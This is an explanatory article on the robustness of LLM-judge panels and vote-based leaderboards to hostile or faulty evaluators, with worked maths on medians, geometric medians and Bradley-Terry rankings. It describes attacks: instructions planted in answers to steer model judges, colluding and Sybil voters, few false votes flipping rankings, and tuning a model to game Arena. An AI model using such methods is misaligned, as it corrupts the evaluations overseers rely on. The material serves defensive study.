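# How robust is consensus-based AI evaluation to adversarial and low-quality evaluators?

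## What is consensus-based evaluation, and who can spoil it?

Consensus-based evaluation means scoring or ranking the outputs of AI systems by combining the judgments of several evaluators. An evaluator, or judge, is a person who scores or compares those outputs, or a language model instructed to do so. The evaluators who judge the same item form a panel. An aggregation rule, such as a mean, a median or a fitted ranking model, turns their judgments into one score or ranking.

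Panels are used because the alternatives are slow or biased. In *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), graduate students compared pairs of chatbot answers and checked the facts with a search engine, which took three to five minutes per comparison. The platform had gathered 240,000 public votes by January 2024, and making that many comparisons with the same checks would have taken 12,000 hours at three minutes each. Developers who test a new version every few days cannot wait that long, so many of them use one strong language model to grade the answers.

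However, a single judge's biases can affect every score it gives. *ROPOLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) lists biases documented in earlier studies, including favoring long answers, text the judge itself wrote, and answers in a certain position. Grading more answers with the same judge does not reduce these biases, and the scores alone do not reveal them. Evaluators use a panel in the hope that different judges will err in different directions.

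### Three forms

The first form is a panel of language-model judges. Other researchers had proposed in 2023 to reduce bias by judging with several large models, and Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) tested smaller, cheaper ones in *Replacing Judges with Juries*. They had Command R from Cohere, Haiku from Anthropic and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI each grade alone. They decided right-or-wrong grades by vote and averaged scores on the 1-to-5 scale, where three judges often produced no clear majority. The panel's ranking of models correlated with a large public ranking at 0.917, compared with 0.817 for GPT-4 as sole judge, and the panel cost seven to eight times less. GPT-4 also ranked another version of GPT-4 second, while the public ranking placed it fourth.

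In separate tests, where the judges marked answers right or wrong, the panel also matched human graders better than GPT-4 did. The wording of GPT-4's prompt mattered a good deal in these tests. On one set of questions, telling GPT-4 not to overthink raised its agreement with human graders from 0.627 to 0.725 (where 1 is perfect agreement), much closer to the panel's 0.763. On another set, Haiku alone did slightly better than the panel it belonged to.

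Chatbot Arena uses the public as judges instead of models. A visitor types a question, and the platform picks two models to answer it, labelled only A and B. The visitor then votes that A is better, B is better, the two are tied, or both are bad (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), the site opened in May 2023 under LMSYS, a collaboration of several universities, and later became a separate project, LMArena. Mehr News reported in *رتبه بندی مدلهای هوش مصنوعی* that by 21 August 2026 the main text ranking was based on more than 7.9 million votes on 394 models. The results now matter commercially, since LMArena (2026) lists OpenAI, Google and xAI among the laboratories it works with and sells evaluations to such companies.

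The third form is an open network in which anyone may run an evaluator, called a node. In *Fortytwo*, Larin, Naumenko and colleagues (2025) describe a network that they designed and named after their company. Each node answers the user's question and then judges pairs of the other nodes' answers. The network combines these comparisons into a ranking, giving more weight to nodes with a good record, and returns the top-ranked answer.

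### From votes to a ranking

Chatbot Arena and Fortytwo both collect comparisons, and both need a rule that turns comparisons into scores. Counting wins would flatter a model that met weak opponents. The usual remedy is the Bradley-Terry model, which Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace to Zermelo in 1929 and to Bradley and Terry in 1952. It gives every item a positive strength *s* and sets

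P(A beats B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Suppose model A has strength 4, B has strength 2 and C has strength 1. A then beats B in 4 out of 6 votes (67%), B beats C equally often, and A beats C in 4 out of 5 (80%). In practice, the platform starts with the votes and looks for the strengths that make those votes most probable. Voters don't have to compare A and C directly, because the votes on A against B and on B against C determine the ratio of A's strength to C's. For the same reason, a false vote on one pair can shift the standing of a model that the voter never saw.

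Leaderboards report the logarithm of a model's strength. On the Elo scale used in chess, a 400-point gap means a tenfold difference in strength. IT之家's *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026) lists the top two models on Arena's text ranking at 1525 and 1507 points in mid-October 2026. If Arena's points follow the same scale, the 18-point lead means that the first model should win about 52.6% of its votes against the second. With a margin that small, even a modest number of bad votes could change the ranking.

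### Kinds of bad evaluator

| Kind | What the evaluator does | What adding honest-looking evaluators of the same mix achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy | Errs at random around the right score | Errors cancel, provided they are independent |
| Biased | Errs in a steady direction, for instance towards long answers | Opposite biases cancel; a common one stays |
| Lazy | Votes without reading | Random votes narrow the gaps between items |
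| Malfunctioning | Returns a meaningless value after a technical fault | The fault keeps its share of the average |
| Colluding | Favours an item by agreement with others | The push keeps its full size |
| Adversarial | Reports anything, perhaps knowing the rule and the other reports, perhaps in league with others | The push keeps its full size, and the attacker can adapt |

The first four kinds are low-quality evaluators, which mean no harm. Computer scientists also call the adversarial kind Byzantine, after a thought experiment about generals who must agree on a plan despite traitors among them. An evaluator can belong to several kinds, and the final score depends less on its motive than on whether its errors correlate with those of other evaluators.

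Suppose nine judges grade an answer that deserves a 3 on a five-point scale, and each makes an independent error of typically 0.9 points. The error of their mean is then typically 0.9 divided by the square root of nine, or 0.3 points. With 900 judges, it falls to 0.03. But if a third of the judges agree to add 1.5 points, the mean rises by half a point in either panel. The larger panel is arguably more misleading, because its smaller random error makes the wrong score look exact. Using the median can limit how far such a group shifts the result, but recruiting more judges in the same proportions cannot.

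Judges can skew a consensus without colluding. If three judges are built on the same underlying model and all rate long answers higher, they shift the mean just as colluding judges would.

Malfunctions are common enough to matter. In tests by Acharya and colleagues, when a judge returned text that the scoring program could not read, the program recorded zeros for every quality being graded. This happened on average in 3.4% of cases on one set of tasks and 0.6% on another across their 13 judges, but the smallest judge failed in 33% of cases on multilingual prompts. These zeros all err in the same direction, so the errors add up instead of cancelling out.

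Lazy voters pose a subtler problem. In *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) replaced a tenth of 55,000 real Arena votes with random ones. Of the three models they followed, one rose five places, one fell five and one stayed where it was. Random votes don't favour any model, so the order should mostly survive if each model has enough votes. But these three models together appeared in fewer than 10% of the comparisons, which made their ranks easier to change by chance. The result shows the risk of ranking models on few comparisons more than the risk of lazy voting itself.

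The remedy also depends on the kind of fault. A program can reject unreadable output, and a comparison with human grades can correct a consistent bias. An adversary who learns of these checks will submit well-formed reports and grade honestly on the items that have human grades. Lazy voters are hard to identify from individual votes, as Zhao and colleagues point out, because careful voters disagree too.

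### What an attacker may control

An attacker controls at least their own reports. They can give a rival's answer the lowest score, or vote for one company's model whenever they recognise its style.

They may also control **the number of their identities**. In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many participants, so a rule meant to give each participant one vote gives that party hundreds. The risk is low for a company that picks its own three judges, higher for a public website, and higher still for an open network that pays its nodes. Fortytwo therefore makes newcomers pass tests that require computing time before they may judge.

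Some attackers act through **the material being judged** rather than by joining the panel. The survey *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) includes an attack that plants instructions to make a model judge select the attacker's answer. Every judge on the panel reads the same planted text, so if honest judges share the weakness it exploits, one submission can mislead most of them at once. In this kind of shared-weakness attack, the number of corrupted evaluators is still zero.

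The last route for an attacker is **the messages between evaluators**. The judges in Verga and colleagues' panel never see one another's scores, so an attacker can't use this route there. In other designs, judges debate or revise their scores after reading other judges' scores, and a persuasive false argument can then change an honest evaluator's report.

### What the guarantees assume

Mathematical guarantees about panels hold only under conditions, and three of these recur throughout the literature.

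The fraction of evaluators, or of reports, that someone or something has corrupted is written α, and it must stay below some limit. For a vote between right and wrong, the limit is one half, since a corrupt majority wins. The limit is stricter for computers that must agree on a common record by exchanging messages. Larin and colleagues restate the classical result that fewer than a third of them may be faulty. It matters whether α counts evaluators or reports, because on a site where one person can vote fifty times, 1% of the visitors may supply far more than 1% of the votes. If attackers can create identities freely, they can make α as large as they want.

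Honest evaluators must also err independently. For language models, this condition is the least likely to hold, because companies train them on much the same text. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) found that on right-or-wrong questions, its 32 model judges together provided about as much information as two independent judges. Discussion weakens independence further, because it is meant to let evaluators influence one another.

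Finally, there must be a true quality for the panel to recover. Acharya and colleagues assume that every answer has one correct score on each attribute, which the judges observe with some error. This assumption suits arithmetic better than essays. Zhao and colleagues gave four committed computer science students unlimited time to grade answers to questions such as how to improve the education system. Agreement never exceeded 0.27 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, and it fell below zero in five of twenty comparisons, even though the students were neither lazy nor hostile. A robust rule applied to their grades would return a number, but it is hard to say what that number would estimate.

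One response, from Li and colleagues, is to judge a panel by how well it reproduces the spread of human opinion. If 60% of people choose one label, 30% a second and 10% a third, the panel should split the same way. The Bradley-Terry model also makes an assumption, that all items fit on a single line from weak to strong. If voters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, as in rock-paper-scissors, no set of strengths reproduces their preferences, even if every vote is honest.

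### Agreement and correctness

Even a panel that meets all three conditions measures what its evaluators respond to, which may differ from what its user wants to know. Evaluators can agree and still be wrong. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), all nine model judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas unanimous independent judges of the same skill would almost always have been right. The test counted a judge as right if it matched the majority of 100 human annotators, so it compared one consensus with another.

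Human voters show a similar gap. In the experiment with graduate students, the public's votes matched an individual expert's in 73% to 83% of cases, while the experts matched each other in 79% and 90%. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the difference to visitors who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. They read the figures as support for the public vote, which is fair for questions of taste, but the disagreement matters more than the agreement when the question is factual.

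Companies can widen this gap without corrupting any voters. In an experiment from *The Leaderboard Illusion*, summarised in The Decoder's *Popular AI benchmark LMArena allegedly favors large providers, study claims*, training on Arena data raised a model's ranking there while its results on outside tests fell slightly. Meta acknowledged entering a version of Llama 4 that it had tuned for the vote, and the untuned version ranked much lower. Voters in such cases report their preferences honestly, so defences against dishonest evaluators would not catch the problem. In 2026 Arena added a separate factuality measure, which extracts checkable claims from the answers and verifies them. Mehr News describes it as a complement to the preference score.

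## How far can a minority of bad evaluators move a combined score?

Suppose four honest evaluators score an answer 6, 7, 7 and 8 out of 10, and a fifth, hostile evaluator gives it 0. The zero lowers the mean from 7 to 5.6, but the median, the middle score when all five are sorted, stays at 7. A score of −1,000 would lower the mean much further but still leave the median at 7, because the median depends only on how many scores lie on each side of it.

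Adding more hostile evaluators lowers the median. A second zero lowers it to 6.5, and a third lowers it to 6, the lowest honest score. With a fourth zero, there are as many hostile evaluators as honest ones, and the median drops to 3, halfway between 0 and the lowest honest score. A fifth lowers it to 0.

As long as honest evaluators outnumber the others, the median stays within the range of the honest scores, because at least one honest score lies at or below it and at least one lies at or above it. How far a minority can move the median depends on how much the honest evaluators disagree. If four honest evaluators gave 2, 7, 7 and 9, three zeros from the others would lower the median from 7 to 2.

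### Breakdown points

The breakdown point of a rule is the smallest share of corrupted reports that can push its result arbitrarily far from the truth. It is 1/N for the mean of N reports, since one report is enough, and one half for the median.

| Rule | Breakdown point | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | One report | A single extreme report can move it without limit |
| Trimmed mean | About the share cut from each end | The operator must guess the bad share in advance |
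| Coordinate-wise median | One half | It handles each attribute separately |
| Geometric median | One half | It can move a long way when the bad share is close to half |

A trimmed mean drops the most extreme scores and averages the rest. Dropping the lowest and highest of 0, 6, 7, 7 and 8 leaves a mean of 6.67. If a second hostile evaluator adds another zero, the rule removes only one of them, and the mean falls to 5. Cutting more scores from each end would fix this, but on an honest panel it would discard good scores.

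How the rule picks the scores to drop also matters. Acharya and colleagues describe a version that drops the reports farthest from the sample mean. If it runs only once, attackers can defeat it by moving the mean. Suppose eight honest evaluators report 7 and two hostile evaluators report 907 and 107. The mean of all ten is 107. The two reports farthest from it are the 907 and one of the honest 7s, so the 107 stays in and the remaining eight reports average 19.5. Dropping four reports this way wouldn't help, because the 107 is equal to the mean. Dropping the two highest and the two lowest would remove both hostile reports.

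Evaluators often score several attributes at once, such as helpfulness and correctness, so each report is a list of numbers, or a vector. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each attribute separately. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the reported vectors. With one attribute, the two are the same.

Acharya and colleagues illustrate the difference with an answer that deserves 2.5 on each of two attributes and a corrupted judge who reports (0, 5). Each score is possible by itself, but the pair is far from the truth. If two honest judges report (2, 2) and (3, 3), the mean of the three reports is (1.67, 3.33), which is 1.18 from the truth. The coordinate-wise median is (2, 3), which is 0.71 away, because the corrupted judge's scores make the median equal the lower honest score on the first attribute and the higher one on the second. The geometric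 median is about (2.2, 2.8), which is 0.41 away.

No formula that uses only the reported scores can reliably find the true score when more than half of the evaluators may be bad. Suppose three evaluators give an answer about 3 and two give it about 8. The correct score is 3 if the three are honest and 8 if the two are honest, but the reports are identical in both cases. Acharya and colleagues note that a corrupted majority can imitate any pattern of scores, which makes the true score impossible to identify. The operator would need information from outside the panel, such as a few evaluations known to be honest.

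### A model of corrupted judges

Acharya and colleagues analyze panels with a model that Peter Huber introduced in 1964. On each answer, judge i works properly with probability 1 − αᵢ, which means it reports the true score plus an error that averages zero. Otherwise, its report may come from any other source. The bad fraction α is the average of the αᵢ and must be below one half.

In this model, corruption affects individual reports, so a judge can fail on one answer and work on the next, which suits malfunctions well. For a hostile evaluator, αᵢ would be close to 1 on every answer the attacker cares about.

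The expected error of the mean follows directly:

expected error = (1/N) × Σ αᵢ (μᵢ − y),

where y is the true score and μᵢ is the average of judge i's corrupted reports. In the opening example, a fifth of the reports are corrupt and equal 0 while the true score is 7, so the formula gives 0.2 × (0 − 7) = −1.4. That is the fall from 7 to 5.6. The formula also confirms that a larger panel doesn't help if the corrupt share stays the same.

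Acharya and colleagues conclude that the mean has "unbounded bias" whenever any corruption is possible. In their proof, one corrupted judge reports a number that grows with the size of the panel. For example, this judge could raise the mean of a 100-judge panel by 5 points by reporting a score 500 points too high.

However, the shift in the mean is unbounded only if the scoring program accepts scores outside the scale, such as 507 on a ten-point scale. If the program requires all scores to lie between 0 and K, no score can be more than K from the truth, and the mean can move by at most αK. Real judges rarely give scores outside the scale anyway. On one of the paper's benchmarks, which used a scale from 0 to 4, the 13 judges' scores ranged from −1 to 4.

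The remaining error is large. The table compares how far bad evaluators can move the mean on a ten-point scale with how far they can move the median of a large panel. It assumes that honest errors follow a bell curve with a typical size of 0.9 points.

| Bad fraction | Mean moves by up to | Median moves by up to |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0 | 0.13 |
| 20% | 2.0 | 0.29 |
| 40% | 4.0 | 0.87 |
| 49% | 4.9 | 1.86 |

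If a share α of the reports is extremely high, the median of all the reports rises to the value that a share 1/(2(1 − α)) of the honest reports fall below. When α is 20%, that share is 62.5%. If the honest reports follow a bell curve, the median is then 0.32 typical errors above their center.

### How RoPoLL works

RoPoLL, the rule that Acharya and colleagues propose, keeps the panel and replaces the mean with the geometric median. No simple formula gives the geometric median of several attributes, so a program approaches it in steps:

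1. Start from the mean of all the reports.
2. Give each report a weight equal to one divided by its distance from the current estimate, with a small minimum distance to avoid dividing by zero.
3. Take the weighted mean as the new estimate.
4. Repeat until the estimate stops changing.

In the opening example, the program starts with an estimate of 5.6. The hostile evaluator's score of zero is 5.6 points away, so its share of the total weight falls from 20% to about 4%. The estimate rises to 6.26, then to 6.40 and 6.55, and eventually settles at 7. The weights apply to one answer only, so being far from the others on this answer doesn't reduce an evaluator's weight on the next. The calculation takes microseconds, while a language model takes seconds to judge an answer. The operator doesn't need to guess how many evaluators are bad.

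The geometric median resists extreme reports because each report pulls the estimate toward itself with the same strength, however far away it is. The geometric median is the point where these pulls cancel out. With the mean, a report's pull grows with its distance from the estimate, like the pull of a stretched spring.

This picture leads to the upper bound. Suppose that a share 1 − α of the reports lies within a distance r of the truth, and the geometric median lies at a larger distance D. Seen from the median, all those reports lie inside a narrow cone around the direction of the truth. The half-angle γ of the cone satisfies sin γ = r/D. Together, the reports in the cone pull towards the truth with a strength of at least (1 − α) cos γ, and the rest can pull the other way with a strength of at most α. The pulls can cancel out only if cos γ is no larger than α/(1 − α), which means that

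D ≤ r × (1 − α)/√(1 − 2α).

The multiplier is 1.03 when 20% of the reports are bad, 1.34 at 40% and 3.6 at 49%, and it grows without limit as the share approaches one half. Acharya and colleagues take the result from work by Stanislav Minsker. It holds wherever the bad reports fall, so it covers colluders who have seen every honest report before choosing their own.

The coordinate-wise median stays within the range of the honest scores on each attribute, so with d attributes its distance from the truth is at most √d × r for any bad minority. With five attributes that bound is 2.24r, which is weaker than the geometric median's bound at most corruption levels but stronger once the bad share exceeds about 47%. With two attributes, it becomes stronger above about 41%. If an operator fears a coordinated group just short of half the panel, the coordinate-wise median, which is also simpler, may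 be the safer choice.

### What no rule can achieve

Acharya and colleagues also prove a lower bound, which applies to every possible way of combining the reports. In the worst case, the expected error is at least a constant times

σ × (√(d/N) + α/(1 − α)),

where σ is the typical error of an honest judge on one attribute. The first term shrinks as the panel grows. The second doesn't depend on N, so even an unlimited number of judges leaves some error if a fixed share of them is bad.

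The second term comes from comparing two possible true scores. Suppose honest errors are 0.9 points, as before, and 20% of evaluators are bad. If the two scores are 0.57 points apart, the bad evaluators can choose their reports so that the full set looks the same whichever score is true. The best any rule can do is choose the midpoint, which is wrong by 0.29 points in either case. The median moves by the same amount in the table above, so for a single attribute and a large panel, no other rule has a better worst case.

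For several attributes, the upper bound proved in the paper does not shrink as the panel grows, even with no corruption. According to the abstract, the upper and lower bounds match in the part that shrinks with panel size, but the proven upper bound has no such part, as noted in a remark in the appendix.

### What the guarantee is worth to a small panel

The geometric argument assumes that enough reports lie close to the truth. Acharya and colleagues then calculate how likely that is when judges err independently. They introduce a safety margin β, which must be smaller than 1/2 − α, and replace α with α + β in the multiplier above. The full bound then holds with a probability of at least

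1 − exp(−Nβ²/2).

This guarantee is weak for the panels people use. Even if no judge is bad, β must stay below one half, so for three judges the guaranteed probability is below 1 − exp(−0.375), or about 31%. If a fifth of the reports are bad, β must stay below 0.3, and that probability falls below 13%.

When 20% of the judges are bad, a 95% guarantee requires a panel of at least 67, and a panel that small is enough only if β is so close to its limit that the multiplier exceeds 11. Acharya and colleagues suggest a default margin of half the available room, which raises the minimum to 267 judges. They also prove a weaker guarantee for judges whose errors are correlated.

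The bound is also large. For four attributes scored from 1 to 5 and a bad fraction of 20%, the constants in the paper's proof give a bound on the distance from the truth that is at least 13σ, whatever margin the operator picks. No two sets of scores on that scale are more than 8 apart, so the bound is informative only if σ is below about 0.6. On the paper's benchmark of this kind, the most accurate judges were wrong by a little under 0.75 points on average. Acharya and colleagues say they did not try to make these constants small, and a sharper proof would lower them.

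The formula is a cautious estimate, so none of this means that small panels fail 69% of the time. One can calculate directly how often bad judges form a majority. If each judge is independently bad with a probability of 20%, at least two judges on a panel of three are bad in 10.4% of cases, while a panel of seven has an honest majority in 96.7% of cases. An honest majority only keeps the median within the range of honest scores, but that is often the protection an operator wants, and it takes seven judges instead of 67.

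### Tests with injected errors

Acharya and colleagues formed four panels, each with three open-weight language models, which anyone can download and run. The panels graded answers from three benchmarks. The reference scores came from human annotators for two benchmarks and from GPT-4 for the third. The team then replaced individual reports with bad ones, at rates from 10% to 50%, and measured how far the combined score was from the reference, using root-mean-square error, which gives large errors extra weight.

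| Injected reports | Mean against geometric median |
|---|---|
| All zeros | Within about 0.3 points of each other |
| Mirror image of the true scores | Within about 0.3 points of each other |
| Each attribute set at random to the lowest or highest score | Error of 1.45 against 1.18, at a 30% rate on one panel |
| Random values far outside the scale | Error of 4,951 against 9.2, at a 40% rate on one panel |
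| True scores plus moderate random noise | Mean slightly better |
| None | Geometric median up to 6.4% worse, typically 0.9% |

The largest gap, on values far outside the scale, is the least informative. The benchmark scores answers from 0 to 4, so a range check would have kept the mean's error on any attribute at 4 or less. The geometric median's error of 9.2 is larger than the whole scale. One reason is that each report was replaced at random, so 35% of the answers had at least two corrupted judges out of three. When most judges are corrupted, neither kind of median has any guarantee of accuracy.

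The near-tie on zeros may be surprising after the opening example. Acharya and colleagues explain that such errors can leave the mean unchanged when they fall in the middle of the scale. That can't be the full explanation, because zero is at the end of the scale. By the paper's formula, a 30% rate of zeros lowers the mean by 0.9 points for an answer that deserves a 3.

Panel size probably matters more. Suppose three judges score an answer that deserves a 3, and all working judges report exactly 3. If one report becomes zero, the mean drops to 2 and the median stays at 3. If two become zero, the mean drops to 1 and the median drops to 0. When each report has a 30% chance of becoming zero, two zeros are common enough that the median has a larger root-mean-square error than the mean, at 1.39 against 1.20. When the chance is 10%, the median does better, at 0.50 against 0.60.

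The geometric median did best when the bad reports were scattered. Random extremes and random values outside the scale are rarely similar, so even two corrupted judges of three may push the combined score in different directions. Judges corrupted to report zero always give the same score, as colluding evaluators would. The experiments are therefore better evidence about judges that malfunction in different ways than about an organized attack. The theory and a larger panel are more relevant support for robustness to an organized attack.

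When the injected reports were the true scores plus noise, all three rules became more accurate as the share of injected reports grew. The injected reports replaced real ones, and their noise had a typical size of 0.8 points and no consistent direction, so they were evidently better than some of the real reports. Averaging handles this kind of random error best, and here the mean had a slight advantage.

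These results rest on 1,000 answers for each of two benchmarks, and on only 100 for the third, according to the version Acharya and colleagues presented at a 2026 workshop. The team recommends the geometric median as the default because operators can't know which kind of error will come next. It performs slightly worse on clean data, but the loss is small enough to make that default reasonable. For panels of three, the gain is much less certain than the headline figures suggest, and the ordinary coordinate-wise median matched the geometric median on everything except random extremes.

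### Eight honest evaluators against seven

Jo (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*, tested the geometric median against evaluators that collude. The design, DecentLLMs, is meant for open networks. One group of language models answers a question, and another group scores every answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as factual accuracy and logic. The network returns the answer with the highest geometric median.

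In the experiment, nine honest workers and one hostile worker answered an exam question. The hostile worker's answer contained advertisements and altered numbers. Eight honest evaluators, built on models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba, gave this answer between 0 and 39 points out of 100 and the best honest answer between 66 and 100. Jo then added hostile evaluators one at a time. Each gave the hostile answer 100 and all the others 0.

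With up to six hostile evaluators out of fifteen, the network still returned a correct answer. With seven, it returned the hostile evaluators' answer, even though honest evaluators outnumbered them eight to seven. Jo attributes this to the theoretical limit of the geometric median, but elsewhere the paper gives that limit as seven bad evaluators out of fifteen, which would make this case safe.

The paper doesn't compare the geometric median with the mean or the ordinary median, but its published scores make that possible. With simple averaging, the best honest answer stays ahead until there are six hostile evaluators, so the geometric median withstood only one more than the mean. The ordinary median of the total scores would have withstood all seven. With seven hostile evaluators, the hostile answer's median is 39, the highest score any honest evaluator gave it, while the best honest answers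 still have a median of 66, the lowest score any honest evaluator gave them.

The reason is probably the same as for the multiplier. The seven hostile evaluators submit the same vector, so their pulls act at a single point. The eight honest pulls can overcome them only if they point in nearly the same direction, within about 29 degrees of their common direction on average. If the honest evaluators disagree about which of the five criteria an answer fails, part of their pull cancels out, and the geometric median can land exactly on the hostile report. A breakdown point of one half only rules out errors of unlimited size, and on a scale that ends at 100, a limited error can be enough for an attacker.

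The test covered a single question, and the hostile answer was easy to recognize. Jo notes that even with three to six hostile evaluators, some honest answers ranked below it. A hostile answer with one subtle error would have scored higher with the honest evaluators, so it would have needed fewer hostile evaluators to win.

### One half or one third

A median has a limit of one half because it needs an honest majority among its reports, and it assumes that someone has already collected those reports in one list. The classical limit of one third applies to a different problem, in which computers exchange messages to agree on such a list without a central authority.

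Suppose a network has N computers, of which up to f may be faulty, and messages may take arbitrarily long. A computer can't wait for all N reports, since the faulty computers may never send theirs, so it has to go ahead after receiving N − f. But the f missing reports may all be from honest computers with slow connections, in which case all f faulty computers are among those that replied. Then only N − 2f of the replies are honest, and they outnumber the f faulty ones only if N is greater than 3f.

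A company that runs its own panel doesn't have this problem, because it receives every report itself and no evaluator can send different scores to different recipients. Its limit is one half. But the lower limit applies again if the company closes the vote before slow evaluators have replied. If four of ten evaluators are hostile, the median of all ten is within the range of honest scores. If the company uses only the first six replies and the hostile evaluators are quick, four of those six replies are hostile.

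DecentLLMs has no central authority but still aims to tolerate bad evaluators up to the limit of one half. This relies on Jo's assumption that messages arrive within a known time and carry signatures that no one can forge. A separate broadcast procedure gives all honest evaluators the same reports. If the network can't guarantee delivery times, the operator should expect the stricter limit to apply even before the median is calculated.

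Voting can also settle on a worse answer than scoring. In some of the systems Jo compares with DecentLLMs, a leader proposes an answer and the others vote on whether to accept it. Jo simulated this on 100 exam questions, assuming the leader proposed the worst answer that could still pass. A two-thirds vote accepted a correct answer on 64 questions and a simple majority on 50, compared with 71 when evaluators scored all the answers and took the best. Real leaders would usually do better than this worst case, but the voting rule does not require them to.

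### Panels drawn from a larger pool

A platform with thousands of evaluators can't ask all of them about every answer, so it draws a small panel each time. Bad evaluators may then be a minority of the pool and still form a majority of some panels. If the pool is large and the draw is random, the number of bad evaluators on a panel follows the same law as the number of heads in a series of biased coin tosses. For a pool that is 30% bad and a panel of five, the chance of at least three bad evaluators is

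10 × 0.3³ × 0.7² + 5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.163.

The table gives the chance of a bad majority for other cases.

| Bad share of the pool | Panel of 3 | Panel of 5 | Panel of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% | under 0.01% |
| 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 0.4% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% | 5.0% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 21.3% |

Larger panels help a great deal when bad evaluators are a small share of the pool, and much less when they are close to half of it. If 40% of the pool is bad, going from three evaluators to fifteen takes five times as many evaluations, and more than one panel in five still has a bad majority.

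If a platform draws a new panel of five for each of 1,000 answers from a pool that is 30% bad, about 163 answers will go to panels with a bad majority. Suppose the bad evaluators give one company's answers the top score and the honest evaluators agree with each other. Scoring each answer by its panel's mean raises the company's average by 30% of the gap between the honest score and the top score, while scoring by the median raises it by about 16% of that gap, or 5% with panels of fifteen. Even the 5% rise can change the order of the leading models on a leaderboard if their scores are close.

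These figures also hold only if evaluators are assigned to panels at random. If evaluators can choose which answers to judge, attackers who make up 30% of the pool can concentrate on the few panels they care about and hold a majority on each.

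## What can be guaranteed when evaluators compare or rank instead of scoring?

When evaluators score answers, a robust rule can limit the damage from a hostile score of zero because it lies far from the other scores. A vote between answers A and B has no extreme values, so a false vote for B looks exactly like an honest one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, many honest voters choose the weaker answer. For example, a third of them choose B when A is twice as strong.

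Taking the median of the votes doesn't protect a ranking from false votes. If a vote for A counts as 1 and a vote for B as 0, the median is 1 whether A wins 51% of the votes or 99%, and the Bradley-Terry model calculates strengths from that percentage. The percentage is a mean, so every false vote moves it. Suppose A wins a share p of the honest votes, and a share α of all votes on the pair are false votes for B. A's share is then (1 − α) × p. A model that wins two thirds of the honest votes therefore loses its majority when a quarter of all votes are false. For the top two models on Arena's text ranking in October 2026, 5% false votes would be enough to erase the leader's narrow majority. According to *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026), even a leaderboard designed in good faith stays vulnerable as long as it relies on the Bradley-Terry model.

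### Three false votes

False votes do the most damage on pairs that few people have compared. Suppose model A has won eight of its ten comparisons with model C, model B has won 200 of its 300 comparisons with C, and A and B have never been compared. These results give A a strength of 4, B a strength of 2 and C a strength of 1, so A ranks first.

An attacker now adds three votes for C over A. A's record against C becomes eight wins and five losses, its strength falls to 1.6, and B takes first place. The attacker never voted on B, and the false votes make up less than 1% of the total. Getting the same result by voting for B over C would take 201 false votes. Any model that had faced only A would also lose strength.

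Honest voters could have cast the same three votes by chance, and a careful platform would report a wide margin of error for A. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) tests for this kind of fragility without any attacker. It calls the top k models robust at a given level if removing that share of the votes cannot change which models are in the group.

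### Filtering out suspicious voters

Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine (2022), in *Byzantine Spectral Ranking*, look for a ranking method that stays accurate even with the worst possible minority of voters. In their model, a share α of the voters is bad. The good voters all vote according to the same Bradley-Terry strengths. The bad voters know those strengths, the good voters' votes, the list of pairs and the algorithm, and they can coordinate. The operator draws the pairs at random and decides in advance which voter compares which pair. A voter asked about the same pair again gives the same answer, so repeating a question adds no information.

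The paper sets out to repair Rank Centrality, a common method of estimating the strengths. The method uses a random walk over the items. At each step, the walk picks one of the current item's rivals at random and moves to it with a probability equal to the share of votes the rival won against the current item. Otherwise it stays where it is. If A beats C in 80% of votes, a walk at C is four times as likely to move to A as a walk at A is to move to C, so the walk spends four times as long on A. The share of time spent on each item is its estimated strength.

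Datar and colleagues prove that if a fixed share of voters always picks the weaker item, this method's error stays above a fixed level for some sets of item strengths, no matter how many votes are collected. The level they prove is only below 0.1% when a fifth of the voters are bad, but in their simulations the damage was far greater. With about 30% of voters bad, the estimated order of 200 items had almost no correlation with the true order.

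A minority can do this because the bad voters always choose the weaker item and honest voters sometimes choose it too. When 30% of voters are bad, the weaker item wins most votes unless its rival is at least 2.5 times as strong. The simulation drew the strengths at random between 1 and 100, so about 60% of pairs had a smaller ratio than that.

The new algorithm gets around the one-bit problem by adding up many votes from the same voter, which gives a number that can be an outlier:

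1. For each item, pick k voters at random and have each of them compare it with all the rivals on its list.
2. Give every rival a plus or a minus sign, and add up each voter's results with those signs.
3. Take the median of the k totals, and mark the voters whose totals lie far from it.
4. If the number of marked voters exceeds a set limit, remove their votes on this item.
5. Do this for every possible pattern of signs, then run Rank Centrality on the votes that remain.

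The signs make it possible to detect bad voters whose totals look normal. Suppose an item is about as strong as its ten rivals, so that honest voters typically give it between three and seven wins. A bad voter who gives it no wins is easy to spot from the total. But a bad voter who prefers the item to the first five rivals and prefers the other five to the item gives it five wins, which looks normal. For this voter, the wins against the first five minus the wins against the other five equal 5, while the average for honest voters is 0.

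The number of sign patterns grows from 1,024 with ten rivals to more than 10¹⁵ with 50, so a faster version splits the rivals into small groups and checks each group separately. Both versions keep bad voters whose totals resemble honest ones, because those voters can't move the result much.

If bad voters are a minority by a fixed margin, the relative error of the fast version is at most

480 × b^(5/2) × max(log n / k, √(log log n / log n)),

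where n is the number of items and b is the ratio of the largest strength to the smallest. The bound shrinks to zero as both the items and the voters per pair increase. With half or more of the voters bad, no algorithm can promise this, for the same reason as with scores.

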